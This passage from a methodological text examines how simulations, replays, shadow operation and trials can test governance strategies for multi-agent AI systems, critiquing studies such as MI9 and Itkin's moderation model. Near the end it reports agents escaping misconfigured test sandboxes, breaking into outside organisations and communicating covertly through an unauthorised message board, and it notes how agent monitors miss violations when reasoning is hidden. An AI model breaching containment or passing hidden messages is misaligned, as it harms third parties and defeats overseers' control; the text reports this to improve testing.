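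### Ground truth and test cases

Suppose a study calls an action harmful whenever its risk score exceeds 0.8, and the strategy blocks those same actions. Recall is then 100% and the false-positive rate is zero, whatever the risk score measures. This is *circular ground truth*. It is easy to spot when the same rule appears in the definition of harm and in the strategy, but harder when a strategy's designers write the test cases in the terms that their strategy uses.

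Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, tested a system that monitors agents as they run and restricts them in stages when they break rules. They compared it with two existing toolsets, built on the monitoring products OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, over 1,033 scenarios. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for the other two. Its SD across scenarios was 4.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for its mean is about ±0.3 points.

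The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Flash scored the results. No real agent took part. Wang and colleagues sensibly argue that a generator can produce failures that are hard to isolate in real logs, including rare and serious ones that a small collection of real logs might not contain, and that other researchers can repeat the test. The team used separate prompts for writing and scoring, and hid the correct answers from the scoring model.

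The generated traces follow MI9's own event format, which records an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The two baselines received no reasoning events, because those tools don't normally capture them. That may be a fair description of the tools, but the size of MI9's lead then depends on how many violations in the traces are visible only in an agent's reasoning. Outside the simulation, many agents may not expose their reasoning, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 would then have blind spots.

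The near absence of false alarms is also suspicious. MI9's reported "false positive rate" was 0.0121%. This is actually a false discovery rate, because it is false alarms divided by detections. One false alarm among eight detections in a single scenario, averaged with 1,032 scenarios that had none, would give that figure. The set includes 362 scenarios without an attack, so MI9 had many chances to raise a false alarm. The result probably reflects how a language model writes logs more than how MI9 would behave in a working bank. Wang and colleagues call for validation in live systems.

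Researchers can also build in a result by choosing the test conditions after seeing how their method performs. To demonstrate this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) made up a statistical prediction method based on an established one, the elastic net, and expected it to have no advantage over the original. Their pre-registered simulation confirmed this. They then made the new method look superior by altering the simulated data until the method beat another competitor in some conditions, dropping the elastic net from the comparison, and reporting only the conditions with few events for each variable.

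Each of these steps has a plausible justification, and readers of the final results would not see any of them. In a governance study, a researcher could similarly add attacks that the circuit breaker catches, leave out the cheap audit that does equally well, and call the remaining scenarios "high-risk settings". Pawel and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, though they admit that a researcher could find the desired result first and register afterwards.

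### Agents, weights and seeds

SWARM's scripted agents pay fines without changing their behaviour, and they don't try to exploit loopholes. Their scripts therefore guarantee that a strategy that works by deterrence will look useless and that one with an obvious loophole will look safe.

Harm weights can also determine which strategy ranks higher. Data rarely constrain these weights, so a designer who sets them after a pilot can often find values that favour the new strategy. Publishing the weight at which the ranking changes lets readers apply their own judgement.

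Reusing the tuning seeds in the final comparison can badly exaggerate a strategy's performance. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured the effect for programs that learn by trial and error. In one task, a tuning tool called DEHB, working with one seed at a time, found settings with an average score of 71 (lower is better), and a simple random search found settings that scored 78. On unseen seeds the scores were 341 and 137, so the ranking reversed. More tuning seeds did not reliably help. When DEHB used five, its settings scored 79 on those seeds and 465 on new ones.

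*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) reports the same effect in a program tuned on a single problem, where only the seeds varied. The settings that did best on one tuning seed lost their advantage on 1,000 other seeds.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that tuning on the test data raised the scores of competing model designs by similar amounts and preserved their ranking. The overfitting was about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. But this finding doesn't apply to comparisons between a strategy and no governance, because the no-governance baseline has no settings to tune and tuning therefore raises only the strategy's score.

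Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good breaker thresholds, each on ten matched seeds with an SE of 0.26 cascades. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would look better than it is by about 1.54 × 0.26 = 0.4 cascades on average. A true benefit of 2.0 would appear, on average, as about 2.4. The inflation is smaller if all ten thresholds share the same seeds, since their errors tend to rise and fall together. It disappears if the researcher measures the chosen threshold again on new seeds.

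### Noisy moderation on a network

In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Igor Itkin simulated a regulator that relies on an unreliable classifier, then tested some of the assumptions behind the result. The model has 240 agents, divided into six communities; 35% of the agents are harmless, 45% productive and 20% dangerous. They learn from rewards and punishments how radically to behave. About 28 agents are *bridge users*, the 12% who most often lie on the shortest path between two other agents. The eleven experiments total 6,720 runs of 500 steps each. All but one used 50 matched seeds per condition, and the other used 20.

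The main experiment compares four levels of classifier error. Usefulness is the agents' average payoff, and the two error columns give shares of all bridge users.

| Classifier | Mean usefulness | Bridge users wrongly flagged | Dangerous bridge users missed | Governance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.213 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Default errors | 2.212 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Many false positives | 2.216 | 0.228 | 0.051 | 0.088 |
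| Many false negatives | 2.211 | 0.053 | 0.152 | 0.057 |

Governance loss is Itkin's own measure:

governance loss = FN × D + FP × P + u²

FN is the share of bridge users who are missed, and FP is the share who are wrongly flagged. D is the share of bridge users who are both dangerous and behaving radically, P is the share of all agents that the regulator punishes, and u is the average probability of punishment. Each of the three terms has a weight of 1.

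Usefulness barely changed, while governance loss more than doubled when false positives were common. Itkin concludes that a regulator who tracked only usefulness would miss the damage.

Most of this follows from the inputs. In the condition with many false positives, Itkin set the classifier to flag 20% of harmless agents and 35% of productive ones. The share of bridge users wrongly flagged should therefore be about 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and the simulation gave 0.228. The regulator punishes about 20% of agents, and about 4.8% of bridge users are dangerous and radical. With the control cost of 0.039 from the perfect classifier, the expected loss is

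0.051 × 0.048 + 0.228 × 0.20 + 0.039 = 0.087

which is almost exactly the simulated 0.088.

The increase also probably does not represent any harm to bridge users. The abstract describes a regulator that penalises whatever the classifier flags, but in the published formula a label affects punishment only for bridge users flagged as dangerous, by multiplying their probability of punishment by a factor m. When m is 1, the labels have no effect on who gets punished. Itkin ran that case too, and the loss with many false positives was still 0.087. The measure multiplies the share of bridge users wrongly flagged by the share of all agents punished, so the loss rises with false positives even if the regulator punishes the wrongly flagged users no more than before.

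The same formula explains why usefulness stays flat. At the default m of 1.35, the wrongly flagged bridge users are 2.7% of all agents and each faces 35% more punishment, which adds only about 1% to total punishment. In another experiment, Itkin varied the cost of each punishment from half to 15 times its base value to see whether classifier errors would then affect usefulness. Usefulness fell from 2.365 to 1.776 over that range, but by the same amount with and without the errors.

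Itkin acknowledges part of this, calling the main result "a proof of concept, not an independent validation". The paper also reports that ordinary error rates over the whole population easily reveal the classifier's problems. Only the outcome measures, usefulness and the share of agents punished, do not reflect them.

#### Equivalence tests and weights

Itkin backs most of the null results with equivalence tests. The margin for usefulness is 0.1, about two SDs across seeds, which Itkin says represents run-to-run noise and not a difference known to matter. The data would support a much narrower margin. With 50 seeds and an SD of about 0.05, even an unmatched 90% interval for the difference between a perfect classifier and one with many false positives is roughly −0.014 to 0.020, which is within 1% of mean usefulness.

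Itkin found that delay and classifier errors don't make each other worse. This is the main null result without an equivalence test, because Itkin saw no natural margin for one. In 1,400 runs, 6% of systems ran away at delays of up to four steps and 30% at eight steps, regardless of the classifier's errors, and the test for an interaction in governance loss gave p = 0.99. The simulation's design also makes this independence almost automatic, because the alarm that drives runaway depends on what agents do, which the labels barely affect.

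Itkin checked the weights by trying all 27 combinations of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three terms. The perfect classifier always had the lowest loss, which was almost guaranteed because both of its error terms are zero. The classifier with many false positives always had the highest loss, and the two in the middle swapped places in 10 combinations.

Which classifier ranks worst depends on how heavily a missed danger is weighted against a wrongful flag. On the published averages, the classifier with many false negatives becomes the worst once a missed danger counts about seven times as much as a wrongful flag. Itkin tried ratios only up to four, but a regulator worried about dangerous content might well choose a higher one.

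#### Testing the premise

Governance loss counts errors only on bridge users, on the premise that these users largely control how far dangerous content spreads. In the tenth experiment, Itkin placed this content mainly on bridge users in some runs and mainly on other agents in the rest. The share of agents behaving radically was 0.218 in both cases. Stronger influence between neighbours, or up to ten times as many links between communities, increased radical behaviour overall but did not create a difference between the two placements.

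The cause was a rule that no parameter could change. Agents in the base model influence only their immediate neighbours, so their position on longer paths can't matter. For the eleventh experiment, Itkin added a contagion that can spread over many steps. An agent may turn dangerous once a minimum fraction of the neighbours who influence it are dangerous. With that minimum set at 35%, dangerous content peaked at 56.1% of agents when it started on bridge users and 36.5% when it started on random other agents. With no minimum, it spread throughout the network, and the starting point mattered little.

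Itkin also started the contagion on agents who had many connections but were not bridge users. It peaked at 55.5%, almost the same as when it started on bridge users. So the peak depended on the number of connections rather than bridge use, and bridge users have about 1.7 times as many connections as other agents.

The contagion runs used 7.5 times as many links between communities as the runs that produced the losses of 0.039 and 0.088, and Itkin did not test contagion at the original density. The premise therefore holds in a network quite different from the one where the study measured governance loss.

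### How to do a sensitivity analysis

In the tenth experiment, two parameter sweeps supported the null result, but adding one new rule overturned it. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the parameter values can therefore give false confidence. A fuller procedure has six steps.

1. *List the assumptions.* Write down every number and rule that could affect the comparison, where it came from, and what else would be plausible. Harm weights, error rates and the agents' ability to learn all belong on the list.
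2. *Vary one assumption at a time*, leaving the others at their default values. This is cheap and shows which assumptions matter on their own. Hamis and colleagues suggest that a modeller may simply fix a parameter that turns out to have no effect.
3. *Vary them jointly*, because two changes may be harmless separately and decisive together. Ten assumptions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so researchers usually take a sample. *Latin hypercube sampling* with 100 settings divides each parameter's range into 100 slices and uses every slice once, in random combinations. The *Sobol method* then estimates how much of the variation in the results comes from each parameter.
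4. *Replace a rule with a rival rule.* Let scripted agents learn, for example, or let failures spread through shared tools instead of messages.
5. *Search for settings where the ranking reverses.* Sometimes a formula gives the break-even point directly, as with the sevenfold weight above. Pawel and colleagues want reviewers to encourage this search by asking where a new method should do worse or break down.
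6. *Report the share of settings in which the ranking holds, and describe the region.* The share alone is hard to interpret because it depends on the ranges that the researcher chose.

Each setting needs several runs, but usually fewer than the main comparison, since the aim is to find out which strategy wins, not to estimate the gap precisely. Using the same seeds at every setting also helps. Where the two strategies are nearly equal, the researcher should call the ranking uncertain or do more runs, so that noise isn't mistaken for a reversal.

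### A ranking that depends on detection delay

In an invented model, each fault starts with one failed agent, and the number of failed agents grows by 50% per step. A circuit breaker detects the fault after d steps and freezes every failed agent, so the fault affects 1.5^d agents in total. The alternative, a contact limit, restricts how many partners each agent can have. It slows growth to 20% per step but does not detect faults, and engineers clear the fault after ten steps. The fault then affects 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 agents, whatever the value of d.

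| Detection delay in steps (invented data) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents affected, circuit breaker | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 25.6 |
| Agents affected, contact limit | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The breaker affects fewer agents than the contact limit when the delay is four steps or less, and more when it is five or longer. A study with a default delay of three would report that the breaker affects 45% fewer agents, but with a delay of six it affects 84% more. If chance events made individual runs vary around these values, more runs at a delay of three would only narrow the interval around 45%.

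The researcher next varies three assumptions together: delays from one to eight steps, growth of 30%, 50% or 70% per step, and a contact limit that leaves 20%, 40% or 60% of that growth. The breaker wins in 36 of the 72 settings. It always wins with a delay of one or two steps and never with seven or eight. With delays of three to six steps, the winner depends on how strong the contact limit is. The growth rate never changes the winner. The share of wins depends heavily on the range of delays chosen. If the researcher had stopped at a delay of four, the breaker would have won in 30 of 36 settings, or 83%.

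The fixed delay is itself a rule that should be tested against an alternative. If the breaker detects half of all faults after two steps and half after six, the average delay is still four, but the average number of agents affected is (2.25 + 11.39) / 2 = 6.8. The contact limit now performs better, because the slow detections add more affected agents than the fast ones prevent.

Another possible rule is that only the first faulty agent can cause others to fail. The number of agents affected then grows by a constant amount per step, 0.5 under the breaker and 0.2 under the contact limit. The two strategies tie at a delay of four steps, close to the previous turning point. At a delay of eight, 5 agents are affected under the breaker and 3 under the contact limit, compared with 25.6 and 6.2 under the original rule. The ranking therefore reverses under both rules, but the size of the gap depends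 on which rule is used.

### What survives

A simulation with uncertain assumptions can still prove that something is possible. In Itkin's model, average payoffs can stay flat while the share of bridge users wrongly flagged rises from zero to 23%. The inputs nearly guarantee this result, but the example shows regulators one way an average can mislead them.

Simulations can also isolate a mechanism. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, runaway escalation disappeared when agents stopped responding to punishment, so within that model, delay causes escalation through the feedback between the agents and the regulator. This result doesn't show whether the same feedback is strong enough to matter elsewhere.

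One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. SWARM's tightest circuit breaker raised toxicity, so a stricter breaker is not always safer. Itkin's tenth experiment refutes the claim that dangerous content always spreads further from bridge users. Both refutations hold even if the simulated system is unlike a typical deployment, provided the general claim was meant to cover systems like it.

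A ranking of strategies is still useful if the study states the conditions under which it holds. In the invented model, the breaker beats the contact limit at every tested growth rate and limit strength, provided detection never takes more than two steps. Operators who know how quickly they detect faults can check whether they meet that condition. Knowing only that the breaker results in 45% fewer affected agents would be of little use to them.

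## What simulated results can say about real deployments

In the invented simulator, there were fewer cascades with the circuit breaker than with no governance. Concluding from this that the circuit breaker will reduce harm in a real deployment requires at least five premises.

For simulated results to apply to a real deployment, the deployed agents have to fail in the same ways as the simulated ones (*similar agents*). Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had been corrupted and tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Few researchers would think to script this failure, and a breaker that reacts to rule violations would probably miss it, because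 no agent broke a rule. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that even a small change, such as rewording a prompt or adding a tool, in effect creates a different agent.

For simulated results to apply to a real deployment, faults there must start and spread about as often as in the simulator (*similar failure rates*), and the agents must have about as many contacts, arranged in much the same way (*similar network*).

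The strategy also needs the same reach and speed in deployment as in the simulation (*similar enforcement*). A simulated breaker can freeze any agent immediately. Reid and colleagues point out that a real operator has this reach only when one organisation governs every agent. When agents from several organisations interact, an operator can freeze its own agents and refuse to deal with the others, but it cannot stop the others from acting.

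Finally, agents and the people around them must not respond to the strategy in ways the simulator leaves out (*no new adaptation*). Agents that lose work whenever they cross a threshold may learn to stay just below it. Staff may check agents' work less carefully once they trust the breaker to catch mistakes.

An earlier example shows how much these premises can matter. Each failed agent could pass its failure to two others, with a 45% chance for each. If a failure causes *m* further failures on average, and *m* is below 1, the average cascade involves 1 / (1 − m) agents. Here *m* is 0.9, so the average is ten. Suppose a strategy cuts the chance from 45% to 30%, which lowers *m* to 0.6. Each row after the first changes one premise.

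| Condition (invented data) | Agents per cascade, no governance | Agents per cascade, with the strategy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 10 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Failures spread less easily (20%, cut to 13.3%) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 18% |
| Three contacts per agent | no limit | 10 | – |
| The strategy reaches only half the agents | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| Agents adapt, and the chance climbs back to 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

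With three contacts, each failure causes more than one further failure on average, so some ungoverned cascades continue until no agents are left to fail. The governed system then has cascades as large as those in the ungoverned simulator.

Even if all five premises hold, harm may not fall in proportion to the number of cascades. In the invented data, cascades fell by a third, but harm fell by only a sixth.

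### Verification and adequacy for a purpose

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Their example is a person who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person goes out because of a death in the family. The promise was not false, but it left out circumstances that mattered. Natural systems are open in the same way, because something outside the model can always affect the result.

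A successful prediction does not show that a model is correct. The model may match the data because two of its errors cancel out, and several different models may match equally well. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a hydrological model's predictions with what happened. None of the predictions was accurate, and several of the models had been calibrated on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

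Oreskes and colleagues still find models useful for challenging existing ideas and for showing where more data would help most. They work in the earth sciences but say the same limits no doubt apply to many artificial intelligence models.

Modellers have long disagreed about whether models can be validated. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts that nobody can establish a model's truth, and adds that it makes little sense to try, because modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. Parker argues that they should instead test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, meaning that people who use it in a specified way, under specified circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose.

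In one of Parker's examples, forecasters use a model to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea above hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. In another, a model ranks water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. Its builders needed it to be reasonably accurate about floods and droughts, but also fast enough to compare many policies and transparent enough to discuss with the people affected. A model that is adequate for one purpose may not be adequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) notes that climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

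Parker is right about what to test, but the test needs evidence. Forecasters can check a storm model after every hurricane, but a simulator that predicts the effect of a new governance strategy usually has no such record, so the older objection still mostly applies to that purpose. The same simulator may well be adequate for finding unexpected failures, or for choosing which three of ten strategies to pilot. An error there would waste a pilot, whereas an error in a forecast of harm could put an unsafe system into use.

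### Validating a simulator

Validation starts with a purpose, such as predicting how the number of cascades will change when an organisation switches on a circuit breaker. Before tuning the simulator, the researcher splits the real data into one part for setting its parameters and another for comparison. Holding back a later period is not enough if the comparison uses the same quantities as the tuning. If the researcher tuned the simulator to produce 600 messages a month, finding about 600 in another month of real data shows mainly that the real system is stable. A harder test uses patterns that played no part in the tuning, such as which agents pass on failures.

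If the comparison fails, the researcher will probably adjust the simulator and try again. The second part of the data has then become calibration data too, as Oreskes and colleagues point out, so a new test needs new data.

The comparison should cover whole distributions, because an average of six cascades a month could mean six every month, or 72 in one month and none in the other eleven. The researcher should also compare the largest cascades, the share of months without any, and how much of the trouble comes from a few agents.

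A simulator can reproduce a system's ordinary behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about a strategy's effect. Suppose two simulators match a real system's cascade counts equally well, so the counts can't be used to choose between them. In simulator A, most cascades start with a few unreliable agents, so freezing those agents prevents a third of cascades. In simulator B, most cascades start with a shared tool, so freezing agents prevents almost none.

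A researcher could use a past change in the real system to distinguish between simulators A and B. For example, if the operator once took its least reliable agents offline for a month, A would predict a drop in cascades and B would not. The researcher should run both simulators with that change and write down the predictions before checking the records. If the operator has never made a suitable change, it can make a small one deliberately.

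### A simulated forum and the real one

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) goes further than most validations of language-model simulations. It reports 30 simulations, each covering 30 days, of the technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site that has since closed. The team calibrated the simulation on ten 30-day windows of real data and compared it with 30 other windows. The agents run on a model without the usual safety training, because such training tends to make simulated arguments too polite. The agents have no memory of their own and receive at most three earlier messages in a thread.

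| Measure over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Unique users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of opening posts from the top 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Mean toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Mean toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

(Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic.)

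Tomašević and colleagues count the first three rows as matches because the 99% intervals overlap. This is a lenient standard, as it is when comparing two strategies. The 95% interval for the difference in daily active users is about 0.9 to 8.3, which excludes zero. For opening posts it is about −32 to 80, so the simulation could be producing up to 14% too many. The researchers describe the agreement as coarse. The matching rows also measure quantities close to those set in calibration, which were the population's size and growth and how often agents post.

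The lower rows matter more for governance. A moderator might want to know what suspending the most active 1% of posters would achieve. Those users wrote about 30% of opening posts on Voat but about 5% in the simulation. The simulation would therefore understate the direct effect of suspending them by a factor of about six, even though its total number of posts is nearly right.

A filter that screens only opening posts would have the opposite problem. Opening posts contribute about 32% of all toxicity in the simulation and 11% on Voat, calculated by multiplying the number of texts by their mean toxicity. The filter would therefore have nearly three times as large a share of the toxicity to screen in the simulation. Average toxicity over all texts is much closer, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat, so it gives little indication of this difference.

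Because their agents have no memory, Tomašević and colleagues found no sign that simulated threads grow more hostile as they get longer, beyond the general difference between posts and comments. Their simulation therefore can't show whether a strategy calms arguments before they escalate. They did not test any moderation policy, but suggest doing so in future work. They also call the forum they simulated a favourable first test for agents without memory, because it is small and fairly quiet and has short threads.

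### Simulated interventions on real cascades

The Bluesky study described earlier did test interventions. Huang simulated three hateful cascades and a harmless one on the real follower networks. For each user, a language model received a profile, the number of followed accounts that had already reposted, and the text of the post. It returned a probability of reposting, which the program used to decide at random whether the user reposted. Huang ran each condition three times.

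The simulated cascades fit some patterns well. Between 97.4% and 99.7% of the real reposters of the hateful posts were hostile to the group concerned, compared with 98% to 100% in the simulation. But every user in the simulated network had reposted the real post, so the fit cannot show whether the language model can tell users who share a post from those who see it and decline. Any random selection of these users would be almost entirely hostile, and simple rule-based models came even closer than the language model, with an average error of about 0.7 percentage points compared with 1.0.

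Even if every user in the networks passed the post to all their followers, it would reach only 8% to 24% of the real hateful cascades, because most reposters did not follow one another.

Huang's first notable intervention removed the 10% of users with the strongest record of engaging with toxic posts. The hateful cascades shrank by 7.5% and 12.9% on two networks but grew on the third, a sparse one. The summary figure of a 10.2% reduction leaves out the third network. Huang attributes the growth to the fragility of a sparse network, but removing users can only take away routes for a post to spread. The growth must come from chance differences between the runs, or from the way the removals changed the descriptions of neighbours in the remaining users' prompts. With three runs, chance is a serious possibility. Many more runs with matched random draws would help separate these explanations.

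Warning labels had a larger effect in the wrong direction, enlarging the cascade on the same sparse network by 29% to 48% under all 15 combinations of wording and position. On the other two networks, the effect was small or absent. Huang considers this consistent with the *implied-truth effect*, but that effect concerns unlabelled posts, which people believe more readily when other posts are labelled. For labelled posts, the experiments with real people that Huang cites found that labels reduce sharing under some conditions.

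A simpler explanation lies in the prompt, which instructs the language model to make hostile users repost inflammatory content with a probability of 0.7 to 0.95. The three hateful posts used indirect language, and the model may have applied this instruction to them because a label warned of hateful content. Varying the label's wording would not reveal this problem, because the instruction stayed the same.

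Huang also collected three more hateful cascades, with more explicit posts. Many people shared these posts to condemn them, and only 0.9% to 20.4% of reposters were hostile. Anyone who applied the first three cascades' results to such posts would assume the wrong mix of hostile and non-hostile reposters. Huang reasonably describes the interventions as hypotheses for platforms to test.

### Language-model agents and recorded logs

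Replacing scripted agents with language models is often the first step towards realism, since a simulation can then use the same agents that an organisation plans to deploy, but it doesn't improve every result. In Huang's study, the language-model agents reproduced the shape of the hateful cascades better than any rule-based model. Their average error in the typical distance between reposters was 0.73, compared with at least 1.06 for the rule-based models. But one simple rule was more accurate on how strongly reposting linked users with similar records of toxic engagement, with an error of 0.014 compared with 0.079 for the language-model agents. That rule had the advantage of using those records directly.

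Researchers who have recorded logs from a real system don't have to guess how often its agents cause harm. In a *replay*, the researcher feeds past actions to the strategy and notes which ones it would have blocked. People then have to judge which actions were harmful, and they can rarely review every action.

Suppose a strategy would have blocked 1,000 of 50,000 recorded actions, and reviewers find that 60 of those were harmful. They also check a random 500 of the 49,000 allowed actions and find no harmful ones. Precision is 6%, which can be estimated fairly well from the log, but recall is much less certain. Finding no harm in 500 actions is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about 290 harmful actions among those allowed, so recall could be anywhere from about 17% to 100%.

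Replay also works only up to the first block. If the strategy had frozen an agent on Monday, the agent would not have taken its recorded actions on Tuesday, and other agents would have received different messages. Counting every later block exaggerates what the strategy would have done, so it is safer to count only the first block in each task.

### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the strategy runs alongside a live system and records what it would block, but blocks nothing. This tests it on current agents doing current work, with only the information available at the time of each decision. A replay can lack that limit if the log includes details that arrived after the decision.

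Shadow operation is a good way to measure detection delay. In the invented model described earlier, the circuit breaker always beat the contact limit if it detected faults within two steps and never did if it took seven or more. A few weeks of shadow operation could show how long detection takes in the real system, as long as enough real faults occur or the operator plants harmless ones. That measurement would be a better basis for choosing between the strategies than another hundred thousand simulated runs.

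A trial that logs the breaker's freezes without carrying them out cannot show what happens after a block. No agent loses work, so none looks for a way around the strategy, and nobody complains about a wrongly frozen agent. As in a replay, the records after the first would-be freeze come from a system that a real freeze would have changed.

### Pilots and the edge of the test

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends moving from simulation to an isolated test environment (a *sandbox*), then to a limited pilot, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage disagree with those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before going on. The paper also notes that pilots often have more human supervision than the final system, and supervisors may quietly correct failures that will appear once the extra supervision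 ends.

It also suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate by a *safety factor* to allow for the simulator's faults. With a factor of five, a rate of 2% becomes 10%. This is a sensible precaution, but the factor is a judgement, not a measurement. If no run failed, any multiple of the observed rate is still zero, so the operator should instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 5.8% after 50 runs without a failure. The method doesn't help with predicted benefits, because a strategy that cuts cascades by 33% in a simulator might increase them in real use, and no safety factor would reveal that.

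A sandbox protects outsiders only if its boundary holds, and in 2026 some sandboxes failed to contain the models being tested. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while under test. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated the same incident and reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

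These incidents are mainly a safety problem, but they also affect what a test can show. If supposedly isolated agents have been communicating, researchers who treat them as independent observations will get intervals that are too narrow. Before a test, researchers should try to reach outside systems from within the sandbox and to pass messages between agents. During the test, they should log every connection, including those that should be impossible.

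### Randomised trials

The most direct evidence of a strategy's effect comes from using it in a randomly chosen set of deployments and comparing them with the rest. Randomisation makes the two groups similar on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. Because agents affect one another, researchers should randomise whole deployments rather than individual agents, and keep the two groups from interacting. If governed agents work with ungoverned ones, a freeze in one group can cause or prevent failures in the other.

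Real deployments have no seeds to match, so a trial needs far more deployments than a simulation needs runs. If monthly outcomes varied as much in real deployments as in the invented runs, a trial would need about 30 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two cascades at the 5% level. Detecting a difference of five units of harm would take about 1,300 in each group, because harm is so skewed. Hardly any organisations could run the second trial, though many could run the first. Researchers with few deployments can instead switch the strategy on and off in randomly chosen weeks, if its effects fade quickly.

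### Field data without randomisation

A comparison of real tasks before and after a change is easier to organise but much harder to interpret. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) tested Governor, a program that labels an agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When the pattern looks risky, such as twelve exploratory steps in a row, Governor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Over eight days of everyday work such as programming and web searches, the agent completed 88.1% of 101 tasks before Governor was introduced and 94.3% of 246 tasks afterwards. Average use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, fell by 44%.

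The gain of 6.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 13, so chance alone could explain it, though that is not very likely. The outcome measured is task success, and a system that completes more tasks does not necessarily do less harm.

Deng used the same model throughout and froze the system prompt, so a change in either can't explain the results. Deng acknowledges other possible explanations, including a change in the tasks or in how the user worked. Suppose the agent succeeds at 98% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 45% to 79%, success would rise from 88.1% to about 94.2% even if Governor had no effect. Easier tasks would probably use fewer tokens as well.

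Comparing tasks within the later period does not solve the problem. Tasks with a Governor warning succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the others. But most rules can be triggered only after a task has run for a while, and Deng notes that the tasks that failed without a warning tended to do so in their first few steps. Such figures can also mislead about individual rules. All 43 tasks that triggered a rule against long sequences succeeded, but Deng disabled the rule because long tasks usually succeeded anyway.

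Randomising each task would remove most of these doubts, and Deng agrees that this would give stronger evidence. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size would require about 325 tasks in each group, which would take about 15 days at the rate of 347 tasks in eight days.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each claim in the table needs more evidence than the one before it, except that a trial can show that a strategy works even if nobody has built a good simulator of the system. The figures in the last column are invented.

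| Claim | Evidence it needs | A sentence that does not exceed the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanism can occur. | One run whose log shows it, and a check that it is not a programming error | "In our simulator, one faulty tool caused failures in agents that had never used it." |
| The strategy reduces cascades in this simulator. | Matched runs on seeds not used for tuning, with an interval for the difference | "In ten matched runs of one simulated world, the breaker reduced cascades by 2.0 per run (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6)." |
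| It beats the alternative under a range of conditions. | A sensitivity analysis that also changes the rules | "The breaker beat the contact limit at every setting we tried in which detection took at most two steps." |
| The simulator resembles this system. | Real data and patterns not used in calibration | "The simulator matched the number of cascades to within 10%, but made the largest ones half as big as the real ones." |
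| The simulator predicts this strategy's effect. | Correct predictions, made in advance, of how the real system responded to similar changes | "The simulator predicted the effects of three earlier rule changes to within a quarter. We have not tested it on a circuit breaker." |
| The strategy would seldom interrupt harmless work here. | Shadow operation, with people reviewing what the strategy would block | "In four weeks of shadow operation, the breaker would have frozen 12 of 400 agents. Reviewers judged nine of the 12 harmless." |
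| The strategy reduces cascades in use. | A randomised trial in real deployments | "In a trial of 60 deployments, the breaker reduced cascades by 2.0 per month (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4)." |
| The strategy will cut harm by 30%. | Trials large enough to measure harm, in deployments like the intended ones, and long enough for agents and staff to adapt | "Over a year in 2,600 hospital deployments, the breaker reduced harm by 30% (95% interval 18% to 42%). We expect a similar effect in similar hospitals while their agents stay much the same." |

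Prakash and colleagues' 56 to 63% reduction in incidents supports a sentence like the one in the second row, as long as the framework's assumed effectiveness is stated with it. Huang's warning-label result supports the sentence "In a simulation prompted with the statement that hostile users share inflammatory posts, warning labels enlarged one of three hateful cascades by 29 to 48%."
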